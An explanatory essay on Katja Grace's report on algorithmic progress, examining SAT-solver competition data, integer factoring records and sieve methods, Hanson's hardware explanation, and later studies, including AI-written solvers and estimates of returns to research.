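# SAT solving, integer factoring and physics simulation in Katja Grace's report on algorithmic progress

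## What the report asked and how it separated software from hardware

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) surveys how fast computer programs have improved for reasons other than faster computers. Grace wrote it as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. MIRI (2013) released it on August 2 as technical report 2013-3, and the current text dates from December 9. The six domains are Boolean satisfiability, or SAT (deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true), game playing (chess and Go), factoring large integers, physics simulation, operations research (mostly mixed integer programming) and machine learning.

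Grace concluded that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware. Improvement tended to come in small increments that form a fairly smooth curve over years. Four years later, the research group AI Impacts repeated the 50 to 100 percent figure in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), but "with low confidence", and added that it had not recently examined the topic carefully.

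### Why Grace collected the data

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any human could design a still smarter machine, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recast this as a problem about returns on investment, asking how much extra ability a program gets back to reinvest when it uses its abilities to improve itself. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron and grows if it leads to more than one. Yudkowsky wanted people on all sides to write down the growth curves they had in mind and check them against history. One question that seemed answerable and relevant to policy was whether early growth would be smooth or "jerky".

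MIRI's release note, *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released*, gives this research program as the reason for collecting the data. Grace reasoned that if the smartest minds are one day software, they can improve as quickly as their algorithms, so it makes sense to study how existing algorithms have improved. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. The size of jumps matters too, because a large jump could give one project a lasting lead over its competitors.

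Grace called the report "a collection of first glances" and did not offer the historical rates as a forecast. Superhuman researchers would probably be more productive than human ones, and mature AI would attract more investment than, say, a chess program.

The underlying question is still open. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI progress would accelerate by itself if each one-unit gain in AI capability raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Their back-of-the-envelope calculation puts the increase at about 9 percent for the period since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising.

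### Fixed hardware, subtraction and logarithms

MIRI and Grace use "algorithmic progress" to mean better performance from the same amount of computing hardware. This includes both new mathematical methods and more efficient code for old ones.

The direct way to measure software progress is to run programs from different years on the same machine, so that any difference in speed comes from the software. The SAT competitions come close to this, since the organizers run all of a year's entries on the same hardware. Grace recommended doing more of this by acquiring historical programs and running them on modern computers. The results still depend on the choice of problems, and problems of a size that only recently became practical will tend to make recent programs look better.

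Where nobody has done such a test, Grace's fallback was to take total progress and subtract an estimate of what hardware contributed. We may not know which machine a given team used, but we know roughly how fast machines improve, and we can often assume that the team had a good one. This is clearly weaker. Any error in the hardware estimate passes straight into the software figure, and if a team simply used more machines or let them run longer, the extra computing looks like better software unless someone accounts for it. (Factoring records suffer badly from this.)

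Hardware's contribution has to be subtracted from the total speedup on a logarithmic scale, because speedups multiply. Suppose a task runs 1,024 times faster than it did some years ago because machines became 32 times faster and a new algorithm needs only one thirty-second as many steps. The total gain is ten doublings. Hardware accounts for five, which leaves five for software, so each contributed half. Subtracting 32 from 1,024 would instead leave 992 for software, or nearly all the gain, but subtracting software's 32 first would attribute nearly all of it to hardware.

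The report's headline finding, that software gains were 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains, compares numbers of doublings. Fifty percent means half as many doublings, which is a much smaller speedup than half the multiple. If hardware gave a 1,024-fold speedup, software gave a 32-fold speedup at 50 percent and a 1,024-fold speedup at 100 percent. Grace's range puts software at a third to a half of the total doublings.

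Rates in different domains are easier to compare in doublings per year, the base-2 logarithm of the yearly speedup. The usual rule of thumb is that hardware doubles in performance every 18 to 24 months, which is 0.5 to 0.67 doublings per year, or about 41 to 59 percent. Software progress 50 to 100 percent as large would be 0.25 to 0.67 doublings per year, so algorithms would double in effectiveness every 1.5 to 4 years.

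### Grace's caveats

Ideally, Grace would have measured how much improvement a year of a clever person's time produces. But effort is hard to measure. Even when a chess program belongs to one person, it is unclear how much time they spend on it or how many of the ideas come from the wider community. So most of the data concern outputs. These are still useful because the number of people working on a problem probably doesn't change much over a few years, so a sudden jump in performance likely has some other cause.

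Whether progress is speeding up or slowing down depends on the unit, since any slowing trend is accelerating by some other measure. If a chess program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) rises roughly linearly. Machine translation seemed to be slowing in percentage accuracy, but Grace noted that an extra percentage point is arguably worth far more to users at 90 percent than at 30 percent. She thought predictions of self-improvement should probably use the same measure for output as for inputs.

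It is easier to score speech recognition in one fixed setting than to measure the range of settings in which it works, and developers may improve whatever is scored. Grace therefore expected well-defined metrics to overstate the progress we care about. But programmers also give up some speed to make their code general and easy to maintain, and it is not obvious how this affects the rate of improvement.

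Grace worried more about examples being chosen after they were known to have improved a lot, since people write about the algorithms that got dramatically better. Her example was a 2004 report in which David Keyes and colleagues made the case for large-scale simulation, which gave them a motive to highlight fast-improving methods. The fusion chart in Grace's physics section comes from that report. She therefore trusted competitions more than retrospective accounts, and problems that people singled out early more than ones they chose after seeing the results. Many of the estimates are best read as optimistic, but they can still indicate how fast progress gets at the high end.

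The choice of the six domains raises the same worry. In the discussion thread MIRI designated for comments on *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, one reader asked why these were natural areas to look at. Another commenter thought they were chosen largely because their data were easiest to obtain, "so as to start under the streetlight". This is a reasonable way to begin a preliminary survey, but it can easily lead to a sample of unusual algorithms.

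### How typical were the six domains?

Sherry and Thompson (2021) chose their algorithms systematically in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, so their results provide a check on Grace's. They identified 11 subfields from the coursework of 20 leading computer science programs, then took one textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s where one existed, 57 in all. From these and more than 1,137 research papers they assembled 113 "algorithm families", each consisting of the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. Textbook authors may themselves favor problems with a clear history of improvement, but this sample is still far broader than Grace's.

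Sherry and Thompson counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced how fast the worst-case number of steps grows with the input size, n. For example, a brute-force method from 1977 for finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum needs on the order of n³ steps, and Ulf Grenander soon found one that needs n². The speedup is the ratio of the two, n, which is a thousandfold for a list of a thousand numbers and a millionfold for a list of a million. They then converted each algorithm family's total speedup into an average yearly rate and compared it with how fast processors improved on a standard benchmark between 1978 and 2017.

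Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even for large inputs. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent per year, typically because someone had replaced a method whose running time grows exponentially with one whose running time grows more slowly. The other results depend heavily on n. The last column below converts Sherry and Thompson's median rates into doublings.

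| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median yearly improvement | Median in doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 0.20 |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 0.36 |

Compared with hardware's 0.5 to 0.67 doublings per year, the median algorithm family progressed about 13 to 17 percent as fast at an input size of a thousand, 30 to 40 percent at a million and 53 to 71 percent at a billion. Only the range for a billion falls within Grace's 50 to 100 percent. The streetlight worry therefore seems justified, because someone who picked a textbook problem at random would usually have found slower progress than Grace did, unless the inputs were enormous. Sherry and Thompson warn that families vary by orders of magnitude, so a handful of case studies is unlikely to represent the field. They cite Grace's work on SAT and factoring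 as part of a "limited, fragmentary view".

Sherry and Thompson's method, however, does not suit two of Grace's domains, SAT solving and physics simulation. They record no improvement when an algorithm goes from one exponential cost to a smaller one, on the grounds that large problems remain impossible. Every known SAT algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, so SAT would score zero however much faster solvers became on the formulas engineers need to solve. Sherry and Thompson also leave out methods that give approximate answers, which excludes most physics simulation. Their survey is good evidence about whether Grace's domains were typical, but rather poor evidence about whether she measured them correctly.

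Sherry and Thompson describe algorithmic improvements as large but infrequent, while Grace found mostly incremental ones. Much of this difference comes from what they counted. Sherry and Thompson counted changes in the growth rate of the number of steps, which are always discrete, and left out the tuning that happens between them. Grace mostly looked at working programs, which benefit from both kinds of improvement.

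### Hanson's hardware explanation

The economist Robin Hanson saw an early draft of Grace's report and thought it was a strange coincidence that algorithms and hardware had improved at roughly the same rate, since they are developed so differently. Huge companies make chips, with massive economies of scale and coordinated internal research, while algorithms mostly come from scattered specialists who watch and copy one another.

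Hanson considered several causes that hardware and software progress might share, including the possibility that digital technologies just improve quickly. He thought the most plausible was that better hardware leads to better algorithms. There may always be plenty of decent ideas, and researchers need computing power to find out which of them work. Hanson later added that people might already know a better algorithm but have no use for it yet. Suppose an old method takes n² steps and a new one takes 1,000 × n. The new method is slower on lists shorter than a thousand items, so nobody will use it if computers can't handle longer lists. Once machines are fast enough for lists of 100,000 items, the new method is 100 times faster. The records would then show a hundredfold gain from software, even though the algorithm was already known and became useful only because hardware improved.

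If Hanson is right, you can still credit five of ten doublings to software and five to hardware, but you can't conclude that software would have produced its five if hardware had not improved. Hanson therefore predicted that gains in serial algorithms would slow down and gains in parallel ones would continue, because serial hardware, which does one operation after another, had already stopped improving so quickly, while parallel hardware had not. He also thought software's dependence on hardware left less room for self-improving algorithms to make huge gains, which bears directly on the question Grace's data were supposed to inform.

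Fairly detailed evidence now exists for the "no use for it yet" version, though it comes from language models and not from SAT, factoring or physics. An earlier estimate put the algorithmic gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known innovations from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold. They credited 88 percent of this, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to Transformers and a better rule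 for dividing computing between model size and training data, both of which matter more as budgets grow. The extrapolation is long, since their largest models had only 29 million parameters.

Hanson's other route, in which hardware helps people find better algorithms, is harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues allow for it by treating computing power for experiments as an input that could limit algorithm research. They also count the fact that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute as evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration.

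## SAT solvers: competition results from 2007 to 2011

The formula that a SAT solver tries to make true is normally a list of clauses, and each clause needs at least one true part. Here is a tiny one:

(A or B) and (not A or B) and (not B or C)

If B were false, one clause would require A to be true and another would require A to be false. So B must be true, which means C must be true too. A can be either, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding the clause (not B or not C) would make it unsatisfiable, because no assignment would satisfy every clause.

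A formula with three variables has only eight assignments to check. Each extra variable doubles that number, so a formula with 300 variables has more assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe. Industrial formulas can have millions of variables, because engineers translate other questions into SAT, such as whether two circuit designs always produce the same output.

### The competition data

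Grace used 190,074 running times on 3,015 formulas from the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, where many solvers attempt the same formulas and the organizers publish the times. Some formulas come from industry, some are handcrafted, and some are randomly generated to be near the limit of what solvers can handle.

Measuring progress requires instances that appear more than once, and 279 of the 1,294 industrial and handcrafted instances did. Grace focused on the 189 that appeared in two consecutive competitions and that at least one entrant solved. Random formulas never repeat, but the organizers draw new ones from the same distributions, so she could also compare 25 types of random problem.

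In 2007 and 2009 the solvers ran on identical machines, with 3.00 GHz Intel Xeon processors, 2 GB of memory and 2 MB of cache (fast memory on the processor). In 2011 the organizers used newer 2.67 GHz Xeons with 32 GB of memory and 8 MB of cache. The newer machines may have been somewhat faster overall despite their lower clock speed, so only the results for 2007 to 2009 completely isolate the effect of software.

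### From running times to yearly rates

For each instance, Grace divided the best time any solver achieved in the later competition by the best time in the earlier one, and called this ratio T1/T0. An instance whose best time fell from 200 seconds to 100 has a ratio of 0.5. She then averaged the ratios, giving every instance equal weight. Comparing total running times would have made the result depend almost entirely on the hardest instances, since the times spanned about six orders of magnitude.

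About half the random problems of each type are satisfiable, and solvers take very different amounts of time on satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones. The median time therefore varies widely depending on which group it falls in, so Grace used the 25th and 75th percentiles of the best times instead.

Each ratio covers two years, so its square root gives the yearly change. The table shows the mean T1/T0, the yearly reduction in solving time, and the equivalent number of speed doublings per year.

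| Instances | 2007–2009, same machines | 2009–2011, new machines | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and handcrafted | 0.75 (13%, 0.21) | 0.41 (36%, 0.64) | 0.65 (19%, 0.31) |
| Random, 25th percentile | 0.89 (6%, 0.08) | 0.47 (31%, 0.54) | 0.78 (12%, 0.18) |
| Random, 75th percentile | 0.59 (23%, 0.38) | 0.30 (45%, 0.87) | 0.51 (29%, 0.49) |

The 19 percent figure is weighted toward the slower period because that period has 138 of the 189 instances. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.41 instead gives a ratio of 0.31 over four years, or about 25 percent less time per year.

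The change in solving time varied widely between instances. For industrial and handcrafted instances, the ratios of new to old times were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so a formula was about as likely to need 10 to 20 percent of its old time as 80 to 90 percent. Times changed by less than 1 percent for about 6 percent of the instances, and a few instances took two to ten times longer. Someone who cared about one formula could easily have seen a sudden jump in speed or no improvement, while the average improved modestly.

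Solving times fell faster for harder instances. Among industrial and handcrafted instances, they fell by 9 percent per year for those that initially took less than a second, 14 percent for those that took 1 to 100 seconds, and 24 percent for those that took longer. Grace pointed out that if this pattern is real, progress on any given problem should slow as the problem gets easier. Some of the pattern is probably due to chance, though, since an instance on which the solvers were unlucky the first time will tend to be solved faster the second time.

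Results on the random problems were mixed. At the 25th percentile, problem types that started below one second became 57 percent slower on average, while times for those that started above 100 seconds fell to 12 percent of their old values. There was no such pattern at the 75th percentile.

### Biases in both directions

Grace left timeouts out of the averages. A formula that no solver could finish in 2007 but that took a minute in 2009 would not count towards the mean, although users would notice that improvement. The averages also omit formulas that solvers could finish in the earlier year but not the later one. There should be fewer of these if solvers are getting better, so the exclusion probably makes progress look slower than it was.

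Luck in the first year has the same effect. Suppose solvers take either 50 or 100 seconds on a formula, by chance, and nobody improves them between competitions. The four equally likely ratios of later to earlier time are 0.5, 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.125, so the solvers appear to have become slower. Grace recognized this problem and concluded that her rates were systematically too low.

Tuning has the opposite effect, because the organizers publish the problems and developers can adjust their solvers to do well on the ones that return. Grace doubted that this mattered much, because the random formulas are new each year and their solving times improved more than those of the other problems. But the improvement was larger only at the 75th percentile, which weakens her argument. Solving times for random formulas fell by 29 percent per year at that percentile, but by 12 percent at the 25th,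 compared with 19 percent for industrial and handcrafted instances.

The choice of average also affects the estimated rate of progress. For ratios spread evenly between 0 and 1, the arithmetic mean is 0.5 and the geometric mean is about 0.37, which correspond to 1 and 1.44 doublings in two years. The arithmetic mean measures how long a bundle of problems takes if you initially spent equal time on each, which is a reasonable thing to measure. But the geometric mean suits a comparison in doublings better, because it averages the doublings themselves. It is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so using it could only have made software progress look faster.

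### Comparison with hardware

The 19 percent yearly reduction is about 0.31 doublings per year, roughly half of hardware's usual 0.5 to 0.67. That is at the bottom of the report's headline range of 50 to 100 percent of the hardware rate, and it includes any speedup from the new machines in 2011. The 13 percent reduction on identical machines is about 0.2 doublings per year, which is below the range at 30 to 40 percent of the hardware rate.

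The fixed-hardware figure is the cleanest of these, but it covers only one two-year interval. From 2009 to 2011, progress was about three times as fast and roughly matched the pace of hardware improvement. Grace thought the difference was probably much too large for the new machines to explain. A harder mix of problems doesn't straightforwardly explain it either, because improvement was faster within each of her three difficulty bands, although the easiest band had only two instances in the later period.

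In her summary, Grace says that SAT solvers improved by 5 to 15 percent per year, depending on the type of problem. These figures are lower than those in her own tables, which give 12 to 29 percent for both periods together and 6 to 23 percent for 2007 to 2009.

### Marques-Silva's records and clause learning

Grace also reproduced two tables of historical solving times from the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva, which differ greatly from the competition results. One instance, bf1355-638, took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold speedup, or 14 doublings. Solving times for three other instances fell from more than 3,000 seconds to less than 12 over the same period.

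The main cause was a new idea called clause learning. Older solvers guess a value for one variable, work out what follows, and guess again. When they reach a contradiction, they go back to the latest guess and try the other value. Suppose a formula rules out A and B both being true, but only indirectly, through a long series of clauses. An older solver sets A to true, guesses values for twenty unrelated variables, sets B to true and reaches the contradiction. It then changes B to false and continues. But whenever it goes back and changes one of the twenty guesses, it may set B to true again and work through the same contradiction, potentially about a million times.

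A solver with clause learning analyzes the contradiction the first time and adds a new clause, (not A or not B), to the formula. From then on, setting A to true immediately makes B false. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to Grasp, a solver from the mid-1990s. In 2001 a solver called Chaff added a way to work out the consequences of each guess with much less computation and a quicker way to choose the next variable. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes a breakthrough around 2000 that improved practical SAT solving by orders of magnitude.

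Grace had two doubts about the tables. Marques-Silva had picked the instances to illustrate fast progress, and it was unclear what hardware the solvers had used. Hardware hardly matters for the jump in 1996, since two years of normal hardware progress would give a speedup of 2 to 2.5 times. Selection is a much bigger problem. Marques-Silva was also one of Grasp's two creators, and the results look very different on other instances or in other years. An instance called 4pipe_4_ooo took 17 seconds with a 2003 version of Chaff and 45 seconds with a solver from 2008. No solver in either table could solve another instance, c6288.

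The tables are still evidence that very large jumps can happen. They also show gains that Grace's competition averages leave out, since many of the biggest came when an instance went from timing out to being easy.

### Old solvers on new machines

Later researchers tested hardware and software against each other directly. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 Xeon. Each solver had 15 minutes per instance on a set of 200. These are the average numbers solved:

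| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. Both combinations solved 124 instances if you count every instance that at least one solver in the group finished. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. This is a higher share than Grace's fixed-hardware figure implies, though the twenty years they studied include Chaff and the improvements that followed it.

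I think the bottom right corner shows the more interesting result. New hardware alone adds 27 solved instances and new software alone adds 41, but both together add 138. The number of instances solved doesn't measure speed, so we can't convert these gains into shares for hardware and software. But the result fits Hanson's suggestion that some algorithms only become useful once the hardware is good enough. Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent different periods. Knuth's basic backtracking solver solved 6 instances on the old machine and 4 on the new one, while his solver with clause learning went from 31 to 98.

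Biere and colleagues call the experiment "bogus". Fichte and colleagues did not check the solvers' answers, and some were wrong. For example, the 2001 solver reported one unsatisfiable formula as satisfiable within a tenth of a second. Biere's group found nine such discrepancies among the old solvers on new hardware, and seven among the new solvers on an old Sun machine. They argue that correcting these would make software look much better, in which case the near-tie understates software's contribution.

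Biere and colleagues avoid the problem in their own study by repairing old solvers and running every solver on the same 2016 hardware. They tested 24 solvers, including most competition winners from 2002 to 2022, on problems from six competitions. Newer solvers consistently solved more. Yearly gains were mostly small, with a jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2005, when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching, and another came between 2016 and 2020, depending on the problems. Progress in SAT solving is therefore more uneven than averages over a few years would suggest.

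On the 2011 problems, Biere and colleagues found that the 2011 winner did better than the 2009 winner, which did better than the 2007 winner, all on the same machine. So at least some of the fast progress from 2009 to 2011 came from better software.

Grace's worry that progress on well-defined metrics overstates the progress we care about seems to apply here too. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all compete in or organize the competitions, and that developers train their solvers on past problems. They also cite work by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, who used SAT solvers as components of a larger optimization program. On all but two families of problems, the competition winners of 2016 to 2020 were no better in that role than MiniSat, a much older solver.

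Adding hardware now mostly means running more processors in parallel, which makes solvers faster more than it increases the number of instances they can solve. In the 2026 competition, the winner of the main track solved 276 instances with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from SAtRes, the research group behind the winning parallel solver. That solver, running on 800 cores, solved 301 instances with a limit of 200 seconds each. It solved 9 percent more instances with a time limit 25 times shorter and a total computing allowance 32 times larger.

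### Solvers improved by AI

Since 2025, AI systems have done some of the research. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes a system in which a language model rewrites selected parts of a simplified solver. The resulting solvers beat leading ones on several sets of problems.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, had AI agents modify entire solvers. The agents started with five solvers from the 2024 competition and received feedback only on that year's problems. Their best solver solved 347 of the 2025 problems, compared with 334 and 331 for the top two competition entrants on the same machines. Most of the easy gains came in the first 5 to 10 of 70 rounds, and returns diminished after that.

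Yu and colleagues present this as a victory over human-designed solvers, but the 2025 winner was partly the work of language models, according to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026). The SAT Competition's rules now place AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate categories and exclude them from the regular prizes (*Competition Tracks*).

Green and colleagues had a coding agent write new solvers from scratch, each for only one family of formulas, such as those that encode a particular puzzle. They did this for 189 families and tested the solvers on formulas the agent had not seen. For each family, they compared the best of three AI-written solvers with the best of four recent competition winners. The AI-written solvers were 5 times as fast on average, including the time needed to check their answers, and won on 121 families.

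The agents worked out what a formula represented and applied a known method that suited it, rather than inventing new algorithms. One solver recognizes formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by showing there are more rooks than the rows can hold.

A fivefold speedup is 2.3 doublings, which would take about 7 to 11 years at the rates Grace measured for industrial and handcrafted instances. The comparison is generous to the AI-written solvers, since each handles only one kind of problem and Green's group used a geometric mean. But Green and colleagues also combined more than a hundred of their prototypes into a general-purpose solver, which won the SAT track of the 2026 competition. (A different solver won the main track overall.)

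### Returns to research effort

Grace would have liked to know how much improvement a given amount of work produces. This is now fairly easy to measure for AI agents. In Green and colleagues' experiment, the first version of a solver took 28 minutes and about $11 to produce on average, and was 1.7 times as fast as the competition winners. A full run cost $37 and produced a solver 4.4 times as fast as the winners.

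Estimates for human research are much rougher. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) defines returns to research as the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort grows by 10 percent per year and efficiency by 20 percent, the returns are 2. If software did the research, a value above 1 would correspond to the growing reaction in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile.

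Their 90 percent interval for SAT solvers runs from about 1.3 to 6.9, entirely above 1. It is so wide partly because they had very little data. Fitting their growth model without relying on prior assumptions takes at least four measurements of efficiency, and Grace's competitions provide three. They also warn that no single number captures software efficiency well, since an innovation may save far more computing on large problems than on small ones. This is a problem for SAT, where Grace found that performance improved more than twice as fast on the hardest instances as on the easiest.

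Forecasts already use estimates like these. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses returns of 1.25 for software in general, based on work by Erdil and colleagues across several domains. It includes about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in the parameter derived from that figure.

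## Factoring: record numbers and the work they took

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. A computer can multiply two 130-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a fast way to recover them from the product. The RSA encryption system, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, relies on this difficulty. Anyone who knows the product can encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes.

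RSA is only safe if the product is too large to factor, so its users want to know how large a number people can manage. In 1991 the inventors' company published a list of products of two secret primes and offered cash for the factors, as Hall (2026) recounts in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* The contest ended in 2007, but people have kept working on the numbers that remain. (The names are confusing. RSA-250 has 250 decimal digits, but RSA-768 has 768 binary digits, or bits, which makes 232 decimal digits.)

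Grace's worry about selection after the fact doesn't apply to the challenge numbers, because the company chose them before anyone knew how long they would take to factor.

### Grace's records

Grace charted the largest numbers factored with general-purpose methods, whose running time depends only on the size of the number. Most of the data came from FactorWorld, a website by the cryptographer Scott Contini, and she estimated earlier records from Carl Pomerance's 1996 article "A Tale of Two Sieves". The record grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, an average of about 5.5 digits per year.

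The 222 is probably a mistake for 232. The list *Integer Factoring Records* goes straight from 200 digits in May 2005 to 232 in December 2009, when a team of 13 factored RSA-768. Grace's summary also applies the rate of 5.5 digits per year to the last two decades, while the body of her report applies it to the period since the 1970s. The rate is about right for both periods, though growth from 116 digits in 1990 to 232 in 2009 is closer to 6 digits per year.

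Grace did not say what share of the progress in factoring came from hardware. Teams trying for a record could use any number of computers for any length of time, and the computing time behind each record rose about ten-thousand-fold after 1990. Grace thought that faster machines might roughly account for this rise. If so, the records show approximately how many digits people could factor in a fixed amount of calendar time, which still reflects both hardware and software.

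Even the ten-thousand-fold figure is rough, because the units changed. Contini's list, *General Purpose Factoring Records*, gives early times in MIPS-years (years on a computer that performs a million instructions per second) and later times in GHz-years (years on a 1 GHz Pentium or AMD processor). Grace treated one GHz-year as 1,000 MIPS-years, which is correct if the processor completes one instruction per clock cycle. Her chart dips where the units change, which suggests that a GHz-year was slightly more than 1,000 MIPS-years.

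The dates of the records can also mislead. The record rose to 176 digits on May 2, 2005 and to 200 a week later, without a sudden improvement in algorithms that week. According to *Integer factorization records*, the team that factored the 200-digit number had been working since December 2003, and the other team had started in February 2005.

### How the two sieves work

The leading general methods since the 1980s have been the quadratic sieve and the number field sieve. Both look for two squares, x² and y², that differ by a multiple of N, the number to factor. Their difference equals (x − y)(x + y), so x − y has a good chance of sharing a factor with N, which a computer can extract quickly.

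The number 1,817 can be factored using the squares of 43 and 47. Dividing 43² by 1,817 leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 47² leaves 392. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 12,544, which is 112². So (43 × 47)² and 112² differ by a multiple of 1,817. Subtracting 112 from 43 × 47 gives 1,909, which shares the factor 23 with 1,817, so 1,817 = 23 × 79.

This worked because 32 and 392 have only the small primes 2 and 7 as prime factors, and each appears an even number of times in their product. The quadratic sieve collects many remainders whose prime factors are all small, then works out which ones to multiply together to get a square. It finds these remainders efficiently because those divisible by a given prime, such as 7, occur at regular intervals, so the program can mark them without testing each one.

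The remainders have about half as many digits as N, and numbers that long rarely factor into small primes. The number field sieve uses two polynomials to set up two linked number systems. Each candidate then produces two numbers that must both factor into small primes, but these numbers are much smaller, so for large N the search succeeds more often.

*Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) describes a full run that factored RSA-240. Choosing polynomials took 76 core-years (years of work by one processor core), and finding 8.9 billion successful candidates took 794. Working out which candidates to combine took another 83 core-years and involved a matrix with 282 million rows.

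These are the standard estimates of how the work grows with N, where ln is the natural logarithm and exp(z) means e to the power z:

Quadratic sieve: exp(√(ln N × ln ln N))

Number field sieve: exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

Both formulas leave out a correction to the exponent that shrinks toward zero as N grows but can be significant for numbers of practical size. Boudot and colleagues warn that this makes the estimate quite inaccurate. At 232 digits, the number field sieve's exponent is about 53, so a 5 percent error in it would change the predicted work 14-fold. The formulas are more useful for comparing numbers of similar size. They predict that RSA-250 should take 2.7 times as much work as RSA-240, and it took 2.8 times as much.

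### A gain that depends on the size of the number

Dividing one formula by the other gives a rough idea of how much the number field sieve saves:

| Digits | Quadratic sieve's work divided by number field sieve's |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 |
| 130 | 1.3 |
| 155 | 4 |
| 200 | 30 |
| 232 | 120 |
| 270 | 650 |

How much the number field sieve improves on the quadratic sieve depends on the size of the number being factored. It takes about three times as much computation as the quadratic sieve at 100 digits, about the same at 130, and 1/120 as much at 232. The quadratic sieve is still useful for smaller numbers, and *cuda-mpqs*, a version that runs on graphics processors (GPUs), factors RSA-100 in 51 seconds on a data-center chip.

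RSA-129 and RSA-130 provide a check on the formulas. They are almost the same size, and according to the formulas, factoring the first with the quadratic sieve should have taken nearly as much work as factoring the second with the number field sieve. The usual figures are 5,000 MIPS-years for RSA-129 with the quadratic sieve in 1994 and 1,000 for RSA-130 with the number field sieve in 1996, so the newer method took about a fifth of the work. If the formulas are wrong by the same factor at 232 digits, the number field sieve reduces the work there by a factor closer to 600 than 120.

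### Actual work against expected work

Grace suggested estimating how quickly the required work should grow with the number of digits, then measuring progress against that expectation, though she found it difficult to choose a reasonable one. But the 1990 record used the quadratic sieve, so the formula for that method's running time gives a rough estimate of how much work later records would have taken without better software.

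Factoring the 116-digit number took 275 MIPS-years in 1990. Factoring RSA-768 took almost 2,000 years of computing on a 2.2 GHz core, which is about 4,400 GHz-years, or 4.4 million MIPS-years by Grace's conversion. RSA-768 therefore took 16,000 times as much work as the 116-digit number. With the quadratic sieve, it would have taken 240 million times as much work as the 116-digit number, according to the formula, so better software apparently reduced the work by a factor of about 15,000.

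| 1990 to 2009 | Multiple | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth in work with the quadratic sieve | 240 million | 27.8 |
| Actual growth in work | 16,000 | 14.0 |
| Saving from software | 15,000 | 13.9 |

By this measure, software accounts for half of the progress, at about 0.7 doublings per year. The other half includes extra spending as well as faster machines. At the usual rate, hardware would have improved by 10 to 13 doublings over the period, and the remaining 1 to 4 doublings would have come from using more machines or running them for longer. Software would then have improved slightly faster than hardware, which is above Grace's range of 50 to 100 percent of the hardware rate.

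By the formulas, the number field sieve accounts for half of the software saving, a factor of about 120. The rest includes better polynomials and code, along with any errors in the formulas and the conversion. If a GHz-year on the 2009 machines equaled 3,000 MIPS-years, the total saving falls to 5,000-fold, or 12.3 doublings. Correcting the quadratic sieve formula could raise the estimate, because the formula predicts 12-fold growth in work between 116 and 129 digits, while the reported figures grew 18-fold.

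A bigger limitation is that the result applies only to numbers of about 232 digits. At 116 digits, the number field sieve takes slightly more computation than the quadratic sieve according to the formulas, so someone factoring only numbers of that size gained nothing from the switch. Much of the software gain exists only because people had enough computing power to attempt larger numbers, as we would expect if Hanson's explanation is right.

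### Records since 2009

The record stood at 232 digits for almost ten years. The next table gives the work each later record should have taken according to the number field sieve formula, with RSA-768 set to 1.

| Number | Digits | Date | Expected work | Reported work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 232 | Dec 2009 | 1 | Almost 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-240 | 240 | Dec 2019 | 2.2 | 953 core-years |
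| RSA-250 | 250 | Feb 2020 | 6 | 2,700 core-years |
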